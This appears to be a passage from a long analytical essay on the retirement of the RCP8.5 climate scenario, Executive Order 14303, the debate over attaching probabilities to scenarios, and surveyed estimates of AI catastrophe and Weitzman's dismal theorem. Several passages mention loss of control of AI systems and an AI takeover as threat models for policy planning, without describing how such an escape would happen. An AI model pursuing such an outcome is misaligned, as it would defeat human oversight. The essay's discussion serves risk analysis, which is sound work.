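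Medium includes only policies officially in force in 2025, leaving out pledges under the Paris Agreement and net-zero targets that no actual policy supports. Its designers offer it as a benchmark for the costs and benefits of further climate action, and warn against treating it as the most likely future. Hausfather agrees, because governments have strengthened their policies over the past two decades and could weaken them, as the United States has done under Trump. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, points out that Medium is warmer than other projections of current policy, and suggests using the whole range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a reference. This is sensible, because a range is less likely than a single curve to be mistaken for a prediction.

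This range runs from about 4.1 to 5.7 watts per square metre in 2100 by his figures, so it includes RCP4.5, which studies once presented as the result of aggressive climate policy. Studies that used the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 to show the benefits of climate action were therefore comparing a scenario far above this range with one inside it.

The modellers matched the new scenarios to measured emissions up to 2023, whereas the previous set used data only up to 2015. They also updated the storylines, and the middle one now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before.

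Climate models will now run to 2150, because 2100 is no longer very far off. In Hausfather's runs, the chance that warming exceeds 4C under the Medium scenario rises from about 3% in 2100 to 25% by 2150. Under the High scenario, it reaches about 60% by 2150, with a 20% chance of exceeding 5C. Quoting only the figures for 2100 makes both scenarios look much safer than they are.

The designers also extended every scenario to 2500, and under the extension of High, temperatures eventually settle at about 6C. Reaching 6C may require burning more than all proved and probable reserves of fossil fuel, and Van Vuuren and colleagues state that they judged plausibility less comprehensively for the years after 2100 than for those before. A newspaper that reported 6C without these caveats would repeat the mistake that researchers made with RCP8.5.

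### The status of SSP3-7.0

According to Pielke, CMIP7 declared RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0, the second highest scenario in the previous set, "implausible". But in the main text of their paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues apply the word only to emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5, and they don't name SSP3-7.0. Pielke could fairly have presented the implausibility of SSP3-7.0 as an inference, because its emissions are about a third higher than those of CMIP7's High scenario, which are the highest the designers find plausible. But the designers also accept that the future could fall outside their range, so it is wrong to report that they rejected SSP3-7.0.

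Pielke has a better argument that does not depend on what the designers wrote. SSP3-7.0 assumes almost 13 billion people in 2100 and a fivefold increase in coal use, and he finds neither remotely plausible. He also quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who refereed the draft version of High and said its upward bend in emissions "seems hard to justify". The designers acknowledge that fossil fuel use in High considerably exceeds known reserves, although it is less than the total geologists think exists.

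By Pielke's count, fossil-fuel emissions up to 2100 are about a fifth lower in the final version of High than in the placeholder published in April, at 3,438 rather than 4,349 billion tonnes. The estimated warming stayed at about 3.3°C, presumably because changes in other gases, land use or air pollution offset most of the cut.

Whether SSP3-7.0 is a current-policy scenario matters because High might be described as one too. AEI's *Constructing Climate Catastrophism* accuses the IPCC of wrongly describing SSP3-7.0 that way in its last assessment. It predicts that researchers will soon treat High as the world's expected path and compare it with a lower scenario to show the benefits of cutting emissions. High's designers clearly warn against this, but Moss and colleagues also published a clear warning in 2010, and many users of RCP8.5 ignored it. Impact researchers will still want a large contrast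 between two scenarios, and High and Low provide one.

### How much was progress?

Expected warming is 1.7C lower under Medium than under RCP8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7C of that difference to real progress. They took the average warming of about 3.5C in the no-policy scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's 2022 report, and subtracted the 2.8C they had calculated for an early version of Medium. The other 1.0C arises because RCP8.5 was never a typical no-policy scenario. The final version of Medium reaches 2.9C, so the same subtraction would now give 0.6C.

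They admit that nobody can know the true starting point. An average of published scenarios gives each one equal weight, although some are surely more likely than others. The database is also fairly recent, and its modellers had already allowed for some of the fall in clean-energy prices since 2011, which would make the estimate of progress too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that evaluates governments' climate plans, lowered its own projection of warming under the policies in force from 3.6C in 2015 to 2.6C in 2026. The improvement is therefore probably between 0.6C and 1.0C, which is substantial but far short of 1.7C.

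Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, denies that policy averted RCP8.5. In his analogy, a father sees his teenage son grow a foot in four years and calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28. The father makes sure his son eats and sleeps well, then takes credit when he stops growing at 6 feet 2. Pielke argues that a scenario has to fit the theory and evidence available when it is created, and that RCP8.5 failed this test in 2011 because it assumed a huge return to coal, including coal turned into liquid fuel, and a sudden slowdown in the long decline of solar prices.

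In 2026 Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on physical science, argued that the change of scenarios shows that climate policies "do consistently reduce global warming". It can't show that, because the designers chose the new range by judgement, and their choice is not evidence of what slowed emissions. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026), written by a co-author of the paper on the new scenarios, also gave the credit to climate action. Another co-author, Chris Smith, was more careful. He told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible. A future can be possible without being the one the world is heading for, but headlines seldom make this distinction.

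Pielke's argument about solar power is weaker than his argument about coal. Solar panels did get cheaper along a trend that was already decades old in 2011, but government support had driven much of that trend. Hausfather and colleagues trace it from American research in the 1970s through German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s to enormous investment in China. An analyst who extended the trend in 2011 would have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that governments would keep supporting solar power.

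Pielke, however, contends that every RCP and SSP scenario includes too much coal. If so, the average baseline of 3.5C is too high, and 0.7C overstates the progress. In a 2021 paper, he, Matthew Burgess and others found that emissions were lower than in the no-policy scenarios partly because incomes had grown more slowly than modellers expected, which is not a success of climate policy.

The evidence on coal makes it hard to believe that the world was ever heading for RCP8.5. A doubling of emissions is a much more plausible path, and cheaper technology and policy together probably prevented some of that increase. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to policy alone, because Hausfather and colleagues expect that clean energy would have become cheaper even without the Paris Agreement.

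### From Project 2025 to the president's post

American conservatives attacked RCP8.5 well before ScenarioMIP dropped it. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump term. McSweeney and colleagues report that the plan called on the new government, on its first day, to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

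On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14303, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). In it, he accused federal agencies of using scientific information in a highly misleading way and gave RCP8.5 as an example. Most of what he wrote about the scenario was accurate. It was a worst case, its coal use exceeded estimates of recoverable reserves, and scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. But his complaint was that agencies had used RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use. The Fourth National Climate Assessment's claim that emissions were tracking RCP8.5 would have been a stronger example.

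In July 2025, the US Energy Department published a climate review that also made this criticism. The five researchers who wrote it dispute much of mainstream climate science. The EPA drew on the review when it proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, but its main argument was about what the Clean Air Act allows it to regulate. The EPA made the finding in 2009, two years before Riahi and colleagues published RCP8.5, so the finding cannot have depended on that scenario.

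By the time President Trump posted about it on 16 May 2026, RCP8.5 was being treated as a failed prediction rather than a worst case. "GOOD RIDDANCE!" he wrote, claiming that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and it had neither built the scenario nor withdrawn it. Pielke had announced the scenario's end on his blog in late April and thought the president's post had surely originated there, though he said Trump "didn't get everything right".

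Newspapers and campaign groups took up the story within days. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, collected examples in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, including a New York Post editorial claiming that the IPCC had "quietly discarded" its dire scenarios. The change was not quiet, since ScenarioMIP had invited public comments on a draft. National Review, a conservative magazine, also treated the change as a defeat for climate alarmism, but its editors conceded that the designers' explanation could be read as "a justification of current climate policy rather than a rejection of it".

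The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5*, published by the free-market advocacy group, blamed the scenario for "numerous costly climate-themed regulations". This claim can at least be checked. It would be true of any regulation whose estimated benefits exceeded its costs only because the agency assumed RCP8.5.

The IPCC replied on 20 May. It corrected the mistake about who had written the paper, described SSP5-8.5 as the most extreme of five illustrative scenarios, and repeated that human activities have unequivocally caused global warming. It declined to comment on the paper to avoid pre-empting its next assessment. It did not mention that its authors had told researchers in 2022 to stop presenting such scenarios as business as usual. Mentioning this would have been its best answer to suspicions of a cover-up, but it would also have meant admitting that something had needed correcting.

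Hausfather and colleagues found the president's position ironic. His administration supports rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and keeping old coal plants open, and the High scenario describes a world that does much the same.

### What the order allows agencies to do

Section 4(e) is the most important part of Executive Order 14303 for worst-case scenarios. It requires federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and tells them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

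The first sentence is good practice, and would have prevented much of the confusion over RCP8.5. It may be hard to follow, because the CMIP7 scenarios come without probabilities. An agency that uses the High scenario will have to estimate its likelihood or admit that it doesn't know.

The second limit is less strict than it looks. It restricts decisions, so agencies can still study extreme scenarios. The exception for pertinent scenarios also covers most stress tests, such as checking whether a dam would survive an extraordinary flood. Read literally, the limit applies only to scenarios that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary. But the order defines neither term, and no official would call her own assumptions overly cautious, so people will disagree about which scenarios are overly precautionary.

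The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who interprets it. Each agency head must put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations, meaning someone the president appointed or a senior executive from outside the career civil service. The order gives people outside government no right to enforce it in court, so an appointee could dismiss a scenario as overly precautionary or find it pertinent depending on whether they like the regulation it supports.

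The order's other example of a misused worst case is a dispute over lobster fishing. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge how fishing affected the endangered North Atlantic right whale, which can become entangled in fishing gear. In the order's account, the agency adopted what it admitted was a "worst-case scenario" for the whale population, even though it believed the scenario was "very likely" wrong. Its proposed measures could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the agency's opinion in 2023 because the search for a worst case had skewed its approach to the evidence.

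The ruling concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a species. A projection that the agency itself thinks is very likely wrong is a poor basis for judging what is likely. Using it that way repeats the mistake of calling RCP8.5 business as usual, which also treats an extreme scenario as a forecast. But the ruling is no reason to avoid worst cases when the legal question is different, such as whether a nuclear plant could withstand a severe earthquake. The order lists the whale projection alongside the use of RCP8.5 as a "higher" scenario, as though the two were equally misleading.

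### Consequences for federal AI risk analysis

The order does not mention AI, but its broad definition of scientific information covers models and analyses in any form, including narrative. If a civilian agency used a story like *AI 2027* to justify a regulation, section 4(e) would probably apply.

Suppose an official proposes safety rules for AI developers and supports them with a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. She has to state how likely the scenario is, although experts disagree widely about that. If she writes 20%, her opponents will ask for evidence she doesn't have. If she writes 1%, an appointee can call the scenario highly unlikely and ask whether it is also overly precautionary. She could reply that the scenario is pertinent because the rules exist to prevent that outcome. That reply seems strong, but the appointee would decide whether to accept it.

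Under another part of the order, employees who present a model's results should mention the important assumptions behind them, which would help her readers. An official who cited the AI Futures Project's timelines would have to disclose that some of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

Much federal work on AI risk may be exempt from these rules. Under section 8(b), they apply to foreign affairs, military matters, national security and homeland security only as far as the agency head decides, "in his or her sole and exclusive discretion". AI-assisted cyberattacks and the theft of AI models by foreign governments would easily count as national security matters. Loss of control of an AI system might too, especially if the system belonged to the military.

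There are good reasons for such an exemption, since defence planners routinely prepare for attacks they think unlikely and may have no honest way of estimating the probability. But the discretion allows the government to apply two standards to the same danger. A defence department could plan for an AI takeover without stating any probability, while a consumer protection agency had to defend its estimate of a much smaller harm. An agency head could also waive the rules for a scenario that suited the administration and enforce them against one that did not. The public might never find out, because security agencies keep much of their analysis secret.

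### Cause or pretext?

Scientists who called RCP8.5 business as usual gave their opponents an accurate criticism to make. It is much less clear that they caused the political attack. Showing that would require evidence that the attack would have been much milder, or would not have happened, if they had labelled the scenario correctly.

The documents suggest that some attack would have come anyway. The 2025 order lists RCP8.5 as a grievance alongside pandemic guidance for schools, the whale projection and diversity programmes, so a government that wanted to discredit federal science had other material. In his 2026 post, Trump used the scenario as an occasion to attack 15 years of Democratic climate politics. His central claim, that the IPCC had confessed to an error, was false, and careful labels in scientific papers would probably not have stopped him from making it.

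The timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Critics had documented the misuse by 2021, and the IPCC rejected the label in 2022. The loudest reaction came in 2026, after the designers had replaced the scenario, which suggests that the correction, or at least the news of it, set it off. But a different president was in office in 2022, so the delay may reflect who held power.

The mislabelling probably affected the form of the attack and how well it worked. The order's paragraph on RCP8.5 is hard to rebut because the scientists' own warnings support most of it. Section 4(e) requires officials to state how likely a scenario is, which takes up a complaint that Hausfather and Peters made in *Nature* in 2020. Without the long history of misuse, the White House would have had more trouble presenting that rule as a defence of good science.

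None of these documents can show how many people lost trust in climate science because of RCP8.5. The order asserts that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over the previous five years, but that period includes most of the pandemic, and the order does not separate the effect of RCP8.5 from the effects of pandemic measures such as school closures. Survey researchers could test whether learning about the mislabelling reduces trust by telling some people about it and others only that modellers had updated their scenarios, then asking both groups how much they trust climate scientists.

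## The dispute over attaching probabilities to scenarios

Climate researchers were arguing about whether scenarios should carry probabilities ten years before RCP8.5 existed. In 2000 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios, produced with six computer models. It offered no "best-guess" scenario and gave none of the 40 a probability. It singled out six as illustrations. In A1FI, a rich world grows quickly on fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide in the air triples by 2100. In B1, countries share wealth more equally and move towards services and clean technology. The report called the six "equally sound", but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

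### Schneider's objection

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that readers would supply their own odds if the experts gave none. He later made the case at length in *Climate Change* (Schneider 2006), arguing that risk is probability multiplied by consequences, so a politician weighing global warming against housing or clean water needs both. He asked colleagues who rejected probabilities why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. An impact would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but people don't make it their main concern because they know the odds are about one in 100 million a year.

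Users soon began supplying their own probabilities, as Schneider had predicted. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US government's Climate Change Science Program, describes many who assumed the probabilities they needed, for example by counting scenarios or treating all parts of the range as equally likely. Webster et al. list five studies from 2001 and 2002, one of them Schneider's own, that estimated the uncertainty in future warming after the IPCC had given only a range. Many users of RCP8.5 later used the words "business as usual" in place of a probability, which also supports Schneider's prediction.

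Schneider's informal attempt to estimate the odds was less convincing. In his lectures he described B1 as egalitarian sharing and A1FI as business as usual and personal gain, and asked who thought B1 was more probable. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen did. But warming under A1FI reaches about 4.6C by 2100, nearly as much as under SSP5-8.5, whose emissions ScenarioMIP now calls implausible. This doesn't show that B1 was more probable, but it suggests that his audiences were judging human nature, which told them little about how much coal people would burn.

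### The case against probabilities

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on frequencies, and that human choices have none, since nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often people choose coal.

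This argument would also rule out giving a probability that the Earth is very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Scientists routinely do that, even though there is only one Earth and so no frequency to count. Schneider accepted that all such numbers are partly subjective. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that someone who knows less can give a wider range, and that researchers already publish probabilistic projections of population and economic growth. They do much worse with technological innovation. The lack of frequencies is a good reason not to present the odds as objective, but experts can still state what they believe.

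People also react to forecasts, so a frightening forecast can make itself wrong by persuading governments to cut emissions. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this problem "largely intractable" for prediction. However, a forecast can change global emissions this way only if it strongly influences its readers and they strongly influence emissions. A harbour authority, for example, can't noticeably change global emissions, so it can treat future climate policy as one more uncertainty and ask for an overall probability of flooding.

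Suppose a government deciding whether to cut emissions assumes that countries will make deep cuts, calculates that warming will be modest, and concludes that the cuts are unnecessary. It has used the effect of a policy as a reason to reject it. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns against this contradiction. The government needs separate probabilities of warming under each policy it is considering, including doing nothing.

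Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, made a better argument, which doesn't depend on frequencies. They described "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, what probabilities to use or how to value the results. They expected these decision-makers to believe whichever expert's probabilities suited their values. They therefore proposed starting from the policies. Analysts would test each policy against thousands of plausible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and look for cheap ways to protect it. They would then ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

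Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage in a severe flood. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worth building if the chance of such a flood during its lifetime is above 5%. An expert who says 10% and one who says 40% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would build it. But if one says 2% and the other 10%, they still have to settle the probability. The method reduces the number of probabilities people must agree on, sometimes to zero. Lempert and colleagues accept that conventional forecasts are probably more useful when scientists can define the problem rigorously or there are few ways to hedge.

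The dispute resumed in 2020, after Hausfather and Peters complained in *Nature* about scenarios without likelihoods. Judy Lawrence of Victoria University of Wellington and two colleagues wrote a letter against assigning probabilities, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020).

*Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, such as yearly emissions, and weakest when it is a complex story. This seems right. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, and it is hard to say which other futures are similar enough to count as a match. The scenarios of 2000 began as stories, but most people who used them took only the emission figures, and it would have helped them to know how likely emissions were to fall within a given range.

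### What climate researchers have tried since

Schneider had more success with probabilities for the climate itself. He and Richard Moss wrote guidance that encouraged IPCC authors to quantify uncertainty in the 2001 report. The IPCC now gives its likelihood words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A "likely" range can leave up to a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside it, which is more than many readers would guess. As with RCP8.5, the word covers only how the climate responds to the emissions, not how probable those emissions are.

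Others have tried to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Venmans and Carr (2022) weighted scenarios to estimate overall probabilities of warming for financial stress tests. They judged emissions far above those expected under current policies, or far below those expected under current pledges, to be relatively unlikely. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions behind the standard pathways with those in probabilistic runs of four energy and economic models. The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, published a guide called *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* in 2025.

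The largest attempt to attach probabilities to scenarios is *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, published in 2024 by Marcus Sarofim of the US Environmental Protection Agency and colleagues. They began with 10,000 equally probable emission paths, based on experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. The experts had to allow for future climate policy. The team then ran every path through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. Radiative forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre in about 0.5% of runs by 2100, 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300.

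Only three of the 10,000 paths had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. The share of runs in which forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre was about 18 times as large, mainly because the model also varied how much carbon the land and oceans absorb and how methane behaves. Critics who judge RCP8.5 by its coal use alone therefore underestimate the chance of reaching its forcing, though that chance remains very small this century.

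Ten million runs make the result look more precise than it is, because they combine the same 10,000 emission paths with more versions of the climate and add no knowledge about emissions. Sarofim and colleagues advise scepticism about the tails of the distribution, and their climate model leaves out thawing permafrost. A statistical method by Liu and Raftery gives similar emissions at the 95th percentile in 2100, but a median almost twice as high. It is reasonable to conclude that 8.5 watts is improbable by 2100 and considerably more likely by 2150. It is much less certain whether the probability for 2100 is 0.5% or 1.5%.

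These estimates have also changed a lot. Sarofim and colleagues report that the estimated chance of exceeding 8.5 watts by 2100 fell from more than 10% to under 1% in 14 years, mostly because researchers now expect lower emissions. Part of the fall comes from a change in assumptions about policy. The older estimate, published by Andrei Sokolov and colleagues in 2009, assumed no climate policy, while the newer one includes the policies experts expect. Grübler and Nakićenović could cite the drop as evidence that nobody should have trusted the earlier number. But a planner who used it would still have been better off than one who expected RCP8.5, and could have seen when the estimate changed.

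The scenario designers still don't assign probabilities. The IPCC's latest assessment described the likelihood of RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 as "low", a term that isn't on its own likelihood scale. For CMIP7, Hausfather notes, the designers judged all seven scenarios plausible but gave none a likelihood. Strandsbjerg Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2022), in *IPCC emission scenarios*, reviewed 280 criticisms of such scenarios published since 1990 and found that complaints about probability had become less prominent, though this doesn't mean users no longer want probabilities. The MIT energy modeller Jennifer Morris told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that leaving users to judge likelihood had made RCP8.5 "really easily misunderstood", and that more scientists now want to communicate likelihoods.

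### The chance of passing 4C, with weights

Readers can estimate for themselves how likely warming is to reach 4C by 2100 under each CMIP7 scenario. In Hausfather's model runs, the chance is about 3% under Medium. Under High, his median is 3.3C and one run in twenty exceeds 4.4C. If the upper half of the results follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, the chance of passing 4C under High is about 14%. The same method gives almost 4% for Medium, compared with about 3% in the runs, so it may overestimate the chances slightly. It gives about 0.5% for Medium-to-Low and even less for the cooler scenarios.

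The weights below are illustrative. The example omits High-to-Low, which has about a 5% chance of passing 4C, and generously assumes that all the lower scenarios are as warm as Medium-to-Low.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of passing 4C by 2100 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 14% | 1.4 points |
| Medium | 50% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| Lower scenarios | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
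| All | 100% | | 3.1% |

With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the total rises to about 5%. People who disagree strongly about politics might therefore disagree only moderately about the chance of 4C. Lempert's approach also works here. A planner who would act on a 5% risk can keep 40% on the lower scenarios and ask how much of the rest would have to go to High for the total to reach 5%. The answer is about 27%, so she only has to decide whether a policy rollback on the scale of High is more or less likely than 27%.

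Spreading 100% of the probability over the new scenarios also assumes that nothing outside their range can happen. Moving 1% of the weight from Medium to SSP5-8.5, which is outside that range and has roughly an 80% chance of passing 4C, would raise the total from 3.1% to almost 4%. The 2024 ensemble has a median of 2.8C and a 95th percentile of 4.2C, which implies about a 7% chance of passing 4C, more than double the total in the table. One reason is that its experts allowed for higher emissions. One in twenty of their paths has emissions above about 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with 55 billion in High.

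Most of the chance of passing 4C in the table comes from uncertainty about the climate's response. If the climate responded exactly as the median run does, none of these scenarios would reach 4C. If emissions were certain to follow Medium and only the response varied, the chance would be 3%, nearly the same as the total. But emissions determine how unusual the response has to be, since warming must exceed the median by about a fifth to pass 4C under High and by almost two-fifths under Medium. High therefore supplies nearly half of the total with only a tenth of the weight. Because the risk depends on emissions and the response together, there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Sarofim and colleagues similarly find that the climate's response contributes more than emissions to the uncertainty about temperature until 2100, and that emissions matter most over several centuries.

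The end date matters more than either set of weights. For 2150, Hausfather puts the chances at 60% under High and 25% under Medium. Combined with the weights in the table, these give a total chance of at least 18%.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Climate researchers published scenarios without probabilities. People who discuss AI catastrophe often do the reverse, giving a single probability, nicknamed "p(doom)", without a scenario.

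In the best-known large survey, conducted in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could accurately report either figure, and readers would come away with very different impressions.

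The team asked another random group about the same outcome, but specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10% and the mean about 19%. These figures are higher than the other group's, which can't be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The more specific wording probably gave respondents a mechanism to picture, which made the outcome seem more likely. Many of the answers therefore can't have been settled estimates that respondents already held.

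Trained forecasters have given much lower probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and about 2% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The two groups debated for months but barely narrowed the gap between their forecasts.

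It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already consider it dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody has a track record on extinction. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, which is a reason to give their low estimates of the danger somewhat less weight, though those estimates could still be right. The survey and the tournament also predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of what experts believe in 2026.

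A single p(doom) usually doesn't specify which outcomes count as doom, and readers need that definition to use the number. The superforecasters' estimate for mass death was more than five times their estimate for extinction, and Grace's question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

Probability estimates also depend on the date they run to. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a long discussion between people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave about 40% and the sceptics about 30%. These estimates were closer partly because the definition was broader, but much of the original disagreement seems to have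 been about when AI could become so dangerous.

The policy assumption behind an estimate of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is the easiest one to overlook. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if companies race without rules and at 5% if governments enforce strict safety standards. If she thinks the two futures are equally likely, her p(doom) is 17.5%. If governments then seem more serious about safety and she raises the chance of strict standards to 80%, her p(doom) falls to 10%, even though she has learned nothing new about the technology.

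A minister deciding whether to introduce the standards should ask her for the probabilities without them (30%) and with them (5%). She reached the 10% by assuming that he would probably introduce them, so if he treats it as a reason not to, the probability is 30%.

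## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the expected cost of extinction from AI

The expected cost of a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and a government can compare this with the price of prevention. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected cost of climate change may be infinite. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", this is true even though the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely. Other economists disputed nearly every assumption. Some people who warn of extinction from AI also argue from a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but the better case for spending money on AI safety doesn't depend on the theorem.

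### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution has a thin tail if outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. The standard example is the normal distribution, or bell curve. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, as a power of their size. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes.

Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a 50% chance of exceeding 3C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5C, roughly in line with the IPCC's 2007 report. The paper then compares the probabilities they give for higher values.

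| Warming of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5C | 15% | 15% |
| 6C | 6% | 2% |
| 10C | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12C | 1 in 125 | 1 in 3 billion |

Warming of 12C is about eight times rarer than warming of 6C under the Pareto curve and more than 60 million times rarer under the normal one. A planner could safely ignore 12C if the normal curve were right, but scientists have little data on such extremes with which to choose between the curves.

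Weitzman's original paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), used even more alarming figures. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added the warming from carbon that heated soils and permafrost would release. This gave a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause 10C of warming, and a 1% chance of 20C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The theorem does not depend on them, and they now look too high, at least for the ordinary measure of sensitivity, which the IPCC's 2021 report put at very likely between 2C and 5C.

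### How the expected cost becomes unlimited

Weitzman starts with how the value of extra consumption changes as people get poorer. He measures consumption, C, after subtracting climate damage, and sets today's level at 1. He assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that people feel the same about gambling a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. Their utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η is their degree of risk aversion. At η = 2, a value Weitzman finds plausible, utility is −1/C and marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, is 1/C². Each time consumption halves, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable.

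He then asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. Because they don't know how rich the world will be by then, they have to multiply the value of the extra unit in each possible future by the probability of that future, then add up the results. The total is the expected marginal utility.

If forecasters know the spread of possible futures, expected marginal utility is finite. If the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, for example, expected marginal utility is exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). Thousands of economics papers rely on formulas like this one.

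Nobody knows s, so forecasters have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of separate studies. Even if a narrow curve fits those observations best, a wider one could have produced them. A careful forecaster therefore averages over normal curves of every width, weighting each by how well it fits the data and her prior beliefs. The result is a Student-t distribution. It looks almost exactly like a normal curve in the middle, but its tails are fat because the few very wide curves supply nearly all the probability far from the centre.

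The total is now finite only if probability falls faster than marginal utility rises. Suppose the data and prior beliefs together give the tail an exponent of 30. Doubling the number of times consumption halves then makes the outcome about a billion times less likely (2^30). Going from 10 halvings to 20 makes an extra unit of consumption only about a million times more valuable (4^10), so those outcomes add less and less to the total. But going from 20 halvings to 40 makes it about a trillion times more valuable (4^20), while the probability again falls only a billionfold. From there on, the value rises faster than the probability falls, and the total grows without limit. More data would raise the exponent and move the turning point further out, but no finite amount of data removes it. Weitzman shows that the same happens for almost any starting distribution if its spread is unknown.

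The infinity in this example comes from outcomes that make no economic sense. Twenty halvings would reduce an income of $50,000 a year to about 5 cents.

### A limit set by the value of survival

Nobody could live on 5 cents a year, so Weitzman adds a floor, a level of consumption below which people die and things can't get any worse. He derives it from the compensation people demand for risking their lives. Someone who wants an extra 1% of a year's consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death values her life at 100 years of consumption. At η = 2, the floor is then about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman presumes that the survival of civilisation, or of life on Earth, is worth far more than this. If it is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, the floor drops to 0.1%. Formally, the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as the value of survival does.

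Once there is a floor, every answer is finite, but it depends heavily on the value of survival. Weitzman calculates that with a value of 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a value of 100, the same formula gives 33%. At η = 2, the share is λq/(1 + λq), where q is the probability of catastrophe and λ is the value of survival. The results below use this formula.

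| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
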